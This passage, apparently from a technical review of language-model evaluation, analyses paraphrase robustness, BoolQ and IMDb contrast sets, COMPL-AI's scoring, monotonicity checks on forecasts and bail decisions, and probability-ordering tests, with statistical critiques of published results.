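These losses are much smaller than the 7.72-point loss that Kostić and colleagues found with synonyms. The models and paraphrases differ, but the gap supports the suspicion that much of the larger loss came from rewording the answer options.

It is doubtful that the remaining 2% shows memorisation. Suppose that a share $e$ of the rewordings makes the question unanswerable and the model then guesses among four options. A model with an original accuracy of $A$ would lose

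$$e\left(1 - \frac{0.25}{A}\right)$$

of its accuracy. With $e = 0.03$, this is 2.2% for GPT-5-mini, close to the 2.4% that Cohen-Inger and colleagues measured. For Gemma-2B, which starts at 47%, it is 1.4%, against measured losses of 1.9% and 1.6%. Three faulty rewordings in a hundred could therefore account for most of the result. They would also explain why more accurate models lost more, which the researchers interpret as a sign of deeper reliance on the benchmark's phrasing. Their checks should have kept $e$ below 3%, but the checks also let through the question about the reciprocal.

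Results on GPQA are another difficulty for the memorisation account. Cohen-Inger and colleagues describe GPQA as too new to have had much influence on training, so if memorisation explained the losses, rewording should lower accuracy less on GPQA than on MMLU. Instead, Gemma-2B lost 15% of its accuracy on GPQA and less than 2% on MMLU, and Gemma-7B lost 11% and less than 2%. The GPQA percentages are imprecise because the version used has only 546 questions and the models score poorly on it.

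Faghih and colleagues argue more generally that memorisation can explain why a model does worse when a question is reworded, but not why it does better. In their data, models often failed on the original and succeeded on the paraphrases. Qwen3-1.7B's graded result changed on 23% of the TruthfulQA questions, but its majority-vote accuracy stayed the same because the gains and losses cancelled out. Memorisation alone can't explain this pattern, but it could account for some of the losses while something else produces the gains.

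Some evidence links sensitivity to wording with contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports that this sensitivity correlates with the level of contamination. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) averages consistency and accuracy over 16 models for each item and treats a divergence between the two as a possible sign that the item leaked into training data. Neither pattern proves that leakage is the cause, because leaked questions may also differ from the others in subject, difficulty or style.

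A better control is to write new questions of the same kind, keep them private, and reword both sets with the same procedure. If rewording lowers scores more on the published questions, memorisation is the likely reason, since faulty rewordings should affect both sets about equally. It takes less work to compare two rewordings with each other and leave out the original. Neither wording has appeared in the training data, so a disagreement between them can't come from verbatim recall of the published text.

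### What remains after the controls

Put together, the controls make a fairly simple procedure:

1. Write several rewordings of each question, including some questions that have never been public. Drop a rewording if either of two different judge models objects, and have people check a sample. Finish this before testing any model.
2. Run every wording, including the original, at least three times, and subtract the disagreement between identical prompts from the disagreement between wordings.
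3. Score the choice and the format separately, and have people grade some replies to each wording to see whether the scorer treats them alike.
4. Report the published and unpublished questions separately, and compare the rewordings with each other as well as with the original.

With 500 questions, five rewordings and three runs, this takes 9,000 replies per model instead of 500, which may be why none of these studies did all of it. Faghih and colleagues came closest, but they didn't repeat identical prompts or use unpublished questions. On GSM8K, where two judges had checked the rewordings, the GPT-4 models they tested and Qwen3-32B changed their answers on 1% to 3% of the questions, compared with about 13% for Llama-3-8B and 19% for Qwen3-0.6B. On factual questions, where only one judge had checked the rewordings, GPT-4.1 changed its answers on 9% of TruthfulQA questions and 14% of SimpleQA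 questions. Some of those changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

These rates compare the original answer with a majority vote, so they are much lower than the 27% of questions that switched at least once in the human check by Hua and colleagues. The rate for a user who asks once, in one wording, falls somewhere in between. All the models in these two studies are well behind the strongest current ones, and the GSM8K results suggest that stronger models change their answers less often. The controls matter even more for stronger models, because if 2% of the paraphrased questions are faulty, those faults could change as many answers as the models' own sensitivity to wording.

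## Changing the answer when the meaning changes: contrast sets and BoolQ

Rewording tests check only whether a model keeps its answer, so a program that answers "yes" to every BoolQ question passes them all. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a test of whether models change their answers when they should. They made small edits to items from ten existing datasets, including BoolQ, that usually changed the correct answer.

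One BoolQ item is about Deion Sanders, who played both American football and baseball professionally. The passage lists his baseball teams and mentions that he "participated in the 1992 World Series with the Braves".

| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series? | no |
| Edited | Did Deion Sanders ever play in a world series? | yes |

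A model that only checks whether the passage connects Sanders with the World Series will answer "yes" to both questions. It gets the edited question right and the original wrong, and we can tell that it ignored the verb only by comparing the two answers.

### What the edits are for

Dataset creators usually draw their training and test questions from the same source, so both contain the same accidental patterns. In SNLI, for example, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in items where it does. A model can learn to treat "cat" as a sign that the sentence doesn't follow and still do well on the test set. Gardner and colleagues wanted edits small enough to leave most of these patterns in place while changing the correct answer. A model that relies on the patterns then gives the old answer, which is now wrong.

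Their definition is geometric. Take an item $x$ and some measure $d$ of the distance between two texts. A contrast set is any sample of items, with their correct answers, that lie close to $x$:

$$C(x) \subseteq \{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

In practice, nobody computes $d$. People who know the dataset well, usually the researchers who created it, decide what counts as a small change and write the edits by hand. They don't look at a model's answers while writing, because that would bias the edits towards one model's weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues also advised against automatic edits, since a program that reliably reverses the correct answer would usually have to be able to do the task already. That was a serious obstacle in 2020. A current language model could probably write many of these edits, but it would be less likely to think of the ones it gets wrong.

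For BoolQ, one researcher wrote 339 edited questions based on 70 originals and another checked them, which took about 16 hours in total. The edits changed adjectives, entities or events. In one case, "Does the president live in the White House?" became a question about whether George Washington lived there. According to the passage, every president since John Adams has lived in the White House. The correct answer therefore changes from yes to no, but working this out requires knowing that Washington came before Adams.

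Like rewordings, contrast edits can be faulty. One of the three BoolQ edits that Gardner and colleagues print has a doubtful answer. The passage is about the film *The Fate of the Furious* and mentions plans for "the ninth and tenth films", which suggests that this one is the eighth. The edited question asks whether it is "the first of multiple movies", and the listed answer is "true", though a careful reader could well say no.

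### Getting the whole set right

Besides accuracy on the edited items, Gardner and colleagues report a stricter score, contrast consistency. A model earns credit for a set only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly. With $N$ sets,

$$\text{contrast consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \; \prod_{x \in s} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y(x)]$$

The product is 1 if every answer in a set is right and 0 otherwise. A program that always answers "yes" therefore fails every set that contains a question whose correct answer is "no".

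RoBERTa, a language model further trained on BoolQ's training questions, scored 86.1% on the original test set and 71.1% on the edited questions. Its contrast consistency was 59.0%, meaning it answered every question correctly in about 41 of the 70 sets. It got roughly 98 edited questions wrong, all in the 29 or so sets it failed, an average of more than three mistakes per failed set.

The score depends heavily on the size of the sets. A BoolQ set has an original and nearly five edits on average, so a model that guesses will get an average-sized set completely right less than 2% of the time. On IMDb, where a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, each set has one original and one edit, so guessing gets 25% of the sets right. RoBERTa's 59.0% on BoolQ is therefore not clearly worse than the 77.8% that another model, BERT, scored on IMDb.

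To check whether the edited items were harder, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the ten datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, much less than the models' scores did. BoolQ wasn't one of the four, so harder questions or faulty answers may account for some of the model's 15-point drop on it. The contrast consistency is also based on only 70 sets, which gives it a 95% margin of about 12 points in either direction.

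### COMPL-AI shows the model an answer

Guldimann and colleagues use the BoolQ contrast set in COMPL-AI, but they changed the test. The model receives the passage, the original question with its correct answer, and the edited question. They include only edits that reverse the answer. In the Sanders example, the model would read that he never won a World Series and then answer whether he ever played in one. The score is the share of edited questions that the model answers correctly.

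Because the correct answer is always the opposite of the one shown, several strategies that involve no reading have predictable scores. If a model repeats the shown answer with probability $c$ and reverses it otherwise, its expected score is

$$c \cdot 0 + (1-c) \cdot 1 = 1 - c$$

| Strategy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Repeat the shown answer | 0 |
| Always say "yes" | the share of originals whose answer is "no", about 0.38 with BoolQ's usual mix |
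| Guess at random | 0.5 |
| Always say "no" | about 0.62 with the same mix |
| Reverse the shown answer | 1 |
| Read the passage and answer correctly | 1 |

The last two strategies get the same score. A one-line program that reads neither the passage nor the edited question can get full marks.

### The 2024 scores

The table lists the published scores of eleven models. The intervals are calculated here on the assumption that Guldimann and colleagues used 60 BoolQ items.

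| Model | BoolQ contrast set | 95% interval | IMDB contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.867 | 0.76 to 0.93 | 0.985 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.717 | 0.59 to 0.81 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.76 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Yi-34B | 0.567 | 0.44 to 0.68 | 0.84 |
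| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.35 | 0.24 to 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.283 | 0.19 to 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.283 | 0.19 to 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.37 | 0.40 |

The sample size of 60 is inferred from the scores, because the description of the test doesn't give one. Every BoolQ score in the table is a multiple of 1/60: 0.867 is 52/60, 0.283 is 17/60 and 0.25 is 15/60. A sample of 120 would also fit, but only if all eleven models got an even number of questions right, which has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening. The researchers may have taken one edit from each of 60 of the 70 sets, but this is a guess.

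With so few items, many of the differences between models could be due to chance. For example, GPT-4 Turbo is only four questions ahead of Llama 3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

Four models score clearly below 0.5. Random guessing would get 17 or fewer of 60 questions right less than once in a thousand attempts, so something must be biasing these models towards the wrong answer, and the obvious candidate is the answer in the prompt. Suppose a model copies that answer in a share $c$ of cases and otherwise answers from the passage, with probability $q$ of being right. Its score is then $(1-c)q$. For Llama 2-13B, $c$ would be 0.5 if the answers it doesn't copy are guesses ($q = 0.5$), and 0.75 if they are always right ($q = 1$). The prompt may encourage copying because it looks like a few-shot prompt with a single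 worked example, whose question is almost identical to the new one.

But copying is only one possible cause. If the sample has BoolQ's usual mix of answers, a model that always answers "yes" would score about 0.38, which is within the intervals for Mixtral-8x7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 2-7B and just outside the interval for Llama 2-13B. The scorer may also have marked replies as wrong because they weren't a plain yes or no. A model that guesses, with half its replies unreadable to the scorer, would score 0.25.

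An evaluator with the individual replies could easily tell these causes apart by counting the unreadable replies, then scoring items where the prompt shows "yes" separately from items where it shows "no". A model that copies does badly on both groups, while one that always says "yes" gets one group entirely wrong and the other entirely right.

A high score is also ambiguous. A model could get GPT-4 Turbo's 0.867 by reversing the shown answer 73% of the time and guessing otherwise. GPT-4 Turbo probably did read the passages, given how well it does on other tests, but this score isn't evidence that it did. A capable model might even infer from the prompt that the answer has changed, since there would be little point in asking nearly the same question again if it hadn't.

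Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model doesn't follow the meaning of the question, but passing doesn't prove that it does, because no finite test can include every possible edit. Passing COMPL-AI's version is much weaker evidence, because a model can get every item right without reading the question.

GPT-4 Turbo's score may also have been close to the highest a careful reader could get. If the answers to the edited questions are only as reliable as BoolQ's original annotations, even a perfect reader would score around 0.9.

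### Film reviews

In the IMDb contrast set, the edits reverse the sentiment of a whole review. A viewer who was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end" becomes one who was "extremely amused" and felt "quite happy". BERT, which the researchers trained on such reviews, classed 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edited reviews correctly. Since each set is a pair, the share of pairs with both reviews right must equal

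$$0.938 + 0.842 - 1 + P(\text{both wrong}) = 0.780 + P(\text{both wrong})$$

The published figure is 0.778, so BERT got almost no pair entirely wrong. (The difference of 0.002 is probably because the accuracies come from slightly different sets of reviews.) A model that gets only one review of a pair right has given both the same label, so nearly all of BERT's failures were failures to change its answer.

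Guldimann and colleagues describe their IMDB test as similar to the BoolQ one, so the prompt presumably includes the first review's label. The scores are consistent with a sample of 200 reviews. Five of the eleven models, from Mixtral-8x7B at 0.47 to GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.545, can't be distinguished from guessing, and Mistral-7B got only 24 of 200 right. Llama 3-70B scored 0.54, but it can probably tell a good review from a bad one, since the far smaller BERT did so 84% of the time on edited reviews. Although BERT had special training, the prompt is a more likely cause of the low scores than the task. A model may repeat the first label, or it may classify the wrong one of the two reviews.

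### What a low score means

The edits in COMPL-AI's BoolQ test change the meaning, but news coverage has presented it as a test of sensitivity to rewording. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, an article about the framework, says it uses "metrics like MMLU and BoolQ" to assess the effect of small changes in a prompt's wording, which is true of MMLU but not of BoolQ. The mistake is understandable because Guldimann and colleagues group the two tests under the same requirement, "Robustness and Predictability", and describe the BoolQ and IMDB edits as "semantically non-preserving" only in the technical appendix. They also credit the BoolQ contrast set to Clark and colleagues instead of Gardner and colleagues.

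If Mistral-7B was copying, its low BoolQ score of 0.283 means that it changed its answers too rarely. Someone who thinks BoolQ tests rewording would conclude the opposite, that the model changes its answers too easily. On the MMLU test, which does use rewordings, Mistral-7B kept 98% of its accuracy. A developer who misread the BoolQ score and trained the model to give steadier answers would probably make the problem worse.

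### Stability and responsiveness together

It is easy to do well on either kind of test by doing badly on the other. Suppose an evaluator gives a model yes/no questions, some with rewordings and some with contrast edits that reverse the answer. Let $S$ (stability) be the share of rewordings after which the model keeps its answer, and $R$ (responsiveness) the share of contrast edits after which it switches. A program that ignores meaning and switches at random with probability $s$ has $S = 1 - s$ and $R = s$. Whatever it gains in responsiveness it loses in stability, and the two always add up to 1. A useful summary is therefore

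$$R + S - 1$$

which is 0 for every such program, including the one that always says "yes", and 1 for a model that switches exactly when it should. For example, a model with a stability of 0.99 and a responsiveness of 0.60 gets 0.59. Another with 0.93 and 0.85 gets 0.78. A test that uses only rewordings would rank the first model higher, although the second is much better at telling whether the meaning has changed. The summary doesn't check whether the answers are right, since a model that is wrong about both questions in a contrast pair has also switched, so an evaluator still needs to report accuracy.

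Rewordings and contrast edits should also change about the same number of words. The contrast edit about Sanders only replaces "win" with "play in", whereas a rewording such as "Has Deion Sanders been on a championship team in baseball's World Series?" replaces most of the sentence. A model that changes its answer only when the text looks very different would wrongly switch after the rewording and wrongly keep its answer after the contrast edit. If the rewordings were all small and the contrast edits all large, the same model would score very well.

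A similar change could fix COMPL-AI's test. The prompt would still show an original question with its answer, but the new question would be a contrast edit half the time and a rewording the other half. The table gives the expected scores if each original appears once with each kind of edit.

| Strategy | COMPL-AI's test | Mixed test | Mixed test, both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the shown answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
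| Guess at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reverse the shown answer | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Read and answer correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest fix is to leave out the shown answer, as Gardner and colleagues did. The test would then no longer measure whether an earlier answer misleads a model, which matters in long conversations, but the score would be much easier to interpret.

The current version of COMPL-AI still includes both contrast sets, although its developers, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, have replaced its MMLU tests with ones based on the harder MMLU-Pro. They warn against comparing scores from the two versions, because several tests now grade written answers instead of token probabilities. A newer model's higher score on the BoolQ contrast set therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it reads more carefully than the models of 2024. If the test still uses 60 questions, it is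 also too small to measure the best models precisely, since a model that gets all 60 right could still have a true error rate of up to about 5%.

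## Monotonicity: answers that must rise or fall in order

Contrast sets work only when someone knows the correct answer to every edited question. For many questions nobody does, either because the event hasn't happened yet or because the model is better at the task than the people evaluating it. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed finding mistakes in such cases by comparing a model's answers with each other.

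Each of their checks is a rule with two parts. $P$ is a relation between questions that a person can verify, and $Q$ is a relation between answers. The rule has to guarantee that if the questions satisfy $P$, the true answers satisfy $Q$. A model $f$ passes if its own answers satisfy $Q$ in every such case:

$$\text{whenever } P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \text{ holds, } Q\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)\big) \text{ holds too}$$

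If the questions satisfy $P$ and the model's answers break $Q$, at least one answer is wrong, though the test doesn't show which one. The tests in the earlier sections follow the same pattern.

| Check | $P$, about the questions | $Q$, about the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Both questions mean the same | The answers are equal |
| Contrast edit (yes/no) | The edit reverses the correct answer | The answers differ |
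| Monotonicity | Both ask for the 100 m world record, the second in a later year | The second time is no slower than the first |

Monotonicity checks have a practical advantage over rewordings. A paraphrase can change the meaning without anyone noticing, so $P$ is often in doubt, but we can confirm that 2032 comes after 2028 without a judge model.

The framework was meant for models that outperform people, and in 2023 the clearest examples were chess engines. Rotating or mirroring a chess position without pawns or castling rights doesn't change who should win. Fluri and colleagues applied such changes to 200,000 positions and compared the evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). The ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions.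 An amateur who can't evaluate these positions can still see that something is wrong. As with contrast sets, passing the test doesn't prove that a model is reliable.

### Forecasts for five years

For the monotonicity test, Fluri and colleagues wrote 50 questions, partly with GPT-4's help, and asked each one for the years 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Some are about sports records, and a record time can only fall. Others ask for totals that can only rise, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest or how many new medicines the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will have approved.

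The prompt contains a worked example about the number of people who will have climbed all 14 of the world's 8,000-metre peaks by 2030. It starts from 44 climbers in 2021, adds 2.5 a year for nine years and arrives at 67. The order can easily break when the model estimates each year separately this way. The yearly increase in the example is two to three climbers. If the model assumes three when asked about 2032, it gets 77, and if it assumes two when asked about 2036, it gets 74. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the answers are inconsistent because the total can't fall.

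To measure how badly a series breaks the order, Fluri and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which compares the ranks the forecasts have with the ranks they should have. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks for year $i$ and no forecasts are equal, then for $n$ years

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With five years this is $1 - \sum d_i^2/20$. It equals 1 if every forecast is in the right place and −1 if the order is completely reversed. They then convert it to a violation between 0 and 1:

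$$\text{violation} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

Suppose a model makes the following forecasts for the men's 100 metres. Since the record should fall, the slowest time gets rank 1.

| Year | Forecast (seconds) | Correct rank | Actual rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9.58 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2028 | 9.55 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2032 | 9.57 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2036 | 9.50 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2040 | 9.49 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

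The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho$ is 0.9 and the violation is 0.05. The forecasts for 2028 and 2032 contradict each other, since a record of 9.55 can't get slower.

Almost any forecast of a record to the hundredth of a second will turn out wrong anyway, so proving that one of the two is wrong adds little. The contradiction says more about the forecasts as estimates. In every possible future, the 2032 record is at least as fast as the 2028 record, so a forecaster's average or median for 2032 must be at least as fast too. (The single most likely value can move the wrong way, but that would be an odd thing to report for a whole series.)

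Fluri and colleagues call a violation "strong" if it exceeds 0.2, which takes more than one small slip.

| What is out of order | $\sum d^2$ | $\rho$ | Violation | Strong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring years swapped | 2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | no |
| Two separate pairs of neighbours swapped | 4 | 0.8 | 0.10 | no |
| 2025 and 2032 swapped | 8 | 0.6 | 0.20 | no |
| 2025 and 2032 swapped, also 2036 and 2040 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |
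| 2025 and 2036 swapped | 18 | 0.1 | 0.45 | yes |
| Everything reversed | 40 | −1 | 1.00 | yes |

There are 120 ways to order five different forecasts. One is correct, 20 break the rule but fall short of the threshold for a strong violation, and 99 are strong violations. A program that printed five random numbers for each series would strongly violate the rule in 82.5% of series, and its average violation would be 0.5.

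### The scores in both papers

Fluri and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They asked every question three times at temperature 0, since the models' answers varied slightly even then, and six times at temperature 0.5. In each case they used the median answer.

| Model | Temperature | Series with a strong violation | Mean violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 42% (21 of 50) | 0.23 |
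| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5 | 26% (13 of 50) | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 16% (8 of 50) | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 12% (6 of 50) | 0.11 |

With 50 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way for the 42% and 10 points for the 16%. The gap between the two models at temperature 0 is probably real, and GPT-4 was also more consistent on negations and paraphrases. The gap between 16% and 12% is too small to distinguish from chance.

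Both columns of results could come from a model that puts some series in perfect order and the rest in random order. If about half of the series were in random order, 42% of all series would have strong violations and the mean violation would be about 0.25, close to GPT-3.5-turbo's 0.23. For GPT-4, a fifth of the series in random order would give strong violations in 16% of all series and a mean violation of 0.10. Other patterns would fit too, but a low average doesn't have to mean many slightly jumbled series.

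Sampling noise probably explains part of GPT-3.5-turbo's result. Its violations fell when Fluri and colleagues took the median of six answers instead of three, although the temperature also changed. They plotted the six answers for some of GPT-4's series and could draw a correctly ordered line through the spread in a few cases, but not in at least one other. They also argue that finding such a line is a very weak standard. If a model expects the 2025 record to lie between 9.50 and 9.55 seconds and the 2030 record between 9.45 and 9.58, an ordered line exists even though the slower end of the range rises when it should fall.

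Guldimann and colleagues include the monotonicity checks in COMPL-AI, where every score runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better. The natural way to convert the violation is to subtract it from 1:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1-\rho}{2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

The worked example then scores 0.95, and a random order scores 0.5 on average. The last column below gives the average correlation, calculated from the published scores by inverting this formula.

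| Model | COMPL-AI score | Implied average $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Yi-34B | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.57 | 0.14 |

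Llama 2-13B's score of 0.57 is only just distinguishable from random order, so reading it as a little over half marks overrates the model. For random order, the score of a single series has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the average over 50 series has a standard error of about 0.035. If COMPL-AI uses the same 50 questions, a program that orders its forecasts at random would score 0.57 or higher about once in 40 attempts. Differences of a few hundredths between models are also too small to interpret.

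On the same scale, the mean violations from 2023 correspond to 0.77 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.89 for GPT-4, about a tenth above the COMPL-AI scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The model versions differ, and COMPL-AI may also run each question only once, treat unreadable replies differently or compute the score in another way. Whatever the reason, scores from the two papers shouldn't go into one ranking.

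### What the ranks leave out

Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so it ignores the size of each error. If the forecasts in the example were 9.58, 9.10, 9.57, 9.05 and 9.00 seconds, their ranks would be the same and the violation would still be 0.05, even though the record would get slower by 0.47 seconds instead of 0.02.

Plausibility doesn't count either. Forecasts of 9.58, 8, 6, 3 and 1 second are in perfect order and score 1.00.

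Equal forecasts are harder to score. Under the rule, the record can't get slower, but it can stay the same. A forecast of no change is sensible, since Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds dates from 2009. But if all five forecasts are 9.58, the formula for $\rho$ with ties divides zero by zero. The evaluator then has to drop the series, call it perfect or give it the score for random order, and the choice affects the average.

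When only some forecasts are equal, the usual method gives them the average of the ranks they share. Here is what happens to three series:

| Forecasts (seconds) | Breaks the rule? | $\rho$ | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.58, 9.55, 9.57, 9.50, 9.49 | yes | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 9.58, 9.58, 9.58, 9.50, 9.50 | no | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 9.58, 9.58, 9.58, 9.58, 9.57 | no | 0.71 | 0.15 |

The only series with a step in the wrong direction gets the best score. A model that forecasts few new records could therefore score worse than one that forecasts steady progress with one such error. One could instead count the pairs of years in the wrong order (one of ten in the first row and none in the others) and also report the largest step in the wrong direction. A constant forecast would then pass, as it should under the rule, but catching a model that gives constant forecasts for everything would require a separate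 accuracy test.

The result depends on the choice of questions as much as on the formula. If a quantity grows quickly and the years are far apart, even rough estimates will be in the right order. The sprint record changes by hundredths of a second, so tiny errors can put the estimates out of order. A few questions are also ambiguous. "How many new medicines will the FDA approve by the year X?" is meant to elicit a running total, but if a model gives the number of approvals *in* that year, its answers may rise and fall without contradicting each other.

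The test also becomes dated, since 2025 is over and a recent model may already know the first answer in each series. That could partly explain a higher score from a newer model, and the questions would need later years to keep scores comparable.

### Bail and longer criminal records

Decisions can have a natural order too. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether suspects should get bail, using real records that the news organisation ProPublica collected to investigate COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Each prompt gave a suspect's sex, age, charge, number of prior convictions and juvenile charges. For each of 1,560 suspects, the researchers created five worse records and five better ones by changing one or two details, such as turning a misdemeanour into a felony or adding a prior conviction.

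In this case, $P$ is the condition that two records are the same except that one is worse, and $Q$ is the requirement that the worse record must not lead to a more favourable decision. Earlier studies asked whether the suspect would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead because the true risk of reoffending might not rise with every extra offence, whereas rewarding a suspect for a worse record is clearly unfair. The rule is therefore a moral one, and it is sound even if nobody knows the right bail decision.

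At temperature 0, the model's answers violated monotonicity for 78 of the 1,560 suspects, or 5%. The main text describes these as cases in which the model changed its decision to refuse bail when given a worse record. The detailed results are much less dramatic, because a move from "no" to "undecided" on a worse record also counts as a violation. The model sometimes answered that it was undecided even though the prompt demanded a yes or no.

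| Temperature | Suspects with a violation | From yes to no | From no to yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 (5.0%) | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 21 (1.35%) | 1 | 1 |

Of the 78 violations at temperature 0, only three are cases where the model refused bail and then granted it on a worse record. In the seven cases under "from yes to no", it presumably granted bail on the original record and refused it on a better one, which is just as unfair. The other 68 all seem to involve an undecided reply. Some of these may show real wavering, but in others the model may just have declined to do a judge's job, which the instruction told it not to do.

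Each of the 1,560 suspects had ten altered records, which makes 15,600 comparisons. If most of the 78 suspects with violations had only one, the rate per comparison is about 0.5%. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the rate is low because the model sees only a handful of facts and can follow a simple rule. That rule could also be a bad one, such as refusing bail to everybody, which would produce no violations. The violation rate should therefore be reported with the share of suspects who got bail.

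Three cases in 1,560 may still be too many for a court. Fluri and colleagues argue that a system shouldn't make even one defendant better off for having committed more crimes. That is a reasonable standard for bail, but the acceptable rate depends on the stakes, and a shop that sorts customer emails could easily tolerate the same rate.

### A specific claim can't be likelier than a general one

The questions about how many Stanley Cup finals the Sharks had reached follow a general rule of probability. If claim $A'$ can only be true when claim $A$ is also true, then

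$$P(A') \leq P(A)$$

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested seven models on this rule. They had GPT-4o write 800 uncertain claims, then removed near-duplicates and claims nobody could sensibly assign a probability to, leaving 517. GPT-4o then wrote a more specific and a more general version of each claim, and the researchers checked and corrected these versions by hand.

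Freedman and Toni kept the more general and more specific versions of each claim close to the original in probability. One claim is that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people, and its more general version adds the possibility that the averages are equal. A specific version adding that left-handed people are also more than twice as tall would be too easy, because any model would rate something so absurd as less likely. Keeping the probabilities close makes the test harder, and the failure rates therefore don't apply to ordinary pairs of claims, which are often further apart in probability.

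The models rated each claim separately from 0% to 100%. The simplest method took the mean of five replies at temperature 0.7. Another, the argumentative method, had the model write arguments for and against the claim, rate their strength and combine those ratings by a formula. The table shows how often the claim ratings were in the right order, for 400 claims per model (100 for GPT-4o).

| Model | Specific version rated lower, direct | General version rated higher, direct | Specific version, with arguments | General version, with arguments |
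|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.0% | 74.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.7% | 77.1% | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 61.8% | 78.8% | 55.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 59.5% | 72.5% | 58.2% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 59.0% | 74.8% | 59.8% | 74.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 54.8% | 73.8% | 51.4% | 65.5% |
| Gemma (7B) | 45.2% | 51.5% | 50.0% | 50.7% |

Two random numbers would be in the right order half the time, so most of these results are poor. Telling the models to think step by step made hardly any difference on average. But Freedman and Toni counted equal ratings as failures, reasoning that their versions always differ at least slightly in probability. That is true of the claims, but a model that rates in steps of five points and gives both versions 70% has only rounded its ratings, not contradicted itself.

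Their last experiment suggests that ties account for some of the failures. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they also calculated a finer rating, the average of the five most probable numbers weighted by probability. With the same prompt, GPT-4o's results rose from 66% to 76% for specific versions and from 74% to 83% for general ones. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 63% to 71% and from 77% to 83%. Two claims rarely get exactly the same average, so fewer ties are a likely cause of the rise, though averaging also removes some of the randomness of single replies. Even with the finer rating, about a quarter of GPT-4o's specific versions failed.

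With direct ratings, all the models did worse on specific versions than on general ones, although the same logical rule applies to both. The added detail may mislead them. People also tend to find a detailed story more believable than the bare claim it contains, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The cause could equally be that GPT-4o's specific versions happened to be closer to the originals than its general ones.

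Here too, counting failures doesn't measure their size, so Freedman and Toni also plotted how far the ratings were out of order. On the general versions, the larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, failed less often than Gemma, but their average error was greater.

### A harder question can't be safer than an easier one

A similar rule applies to a model's confidence in its answers to related questions. One constructed example is the question "In which city was the author of *Dracula* born?" To answer it, a model has to know that Bram Stoker wrote the book and that he was born in Dublin. "In which city was Bram Stoker born?" requires only the second fact, so a model should be at least as confident in its answer.

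Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested this on two-step questions from a dataset called MuSiQue. They asked the model the same question 16 times at temperature 0.5, had a language model group the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence $\bar c$. A violation occurs when the full question $x$ gets a higher value than the easier question $x'$ that it contains:

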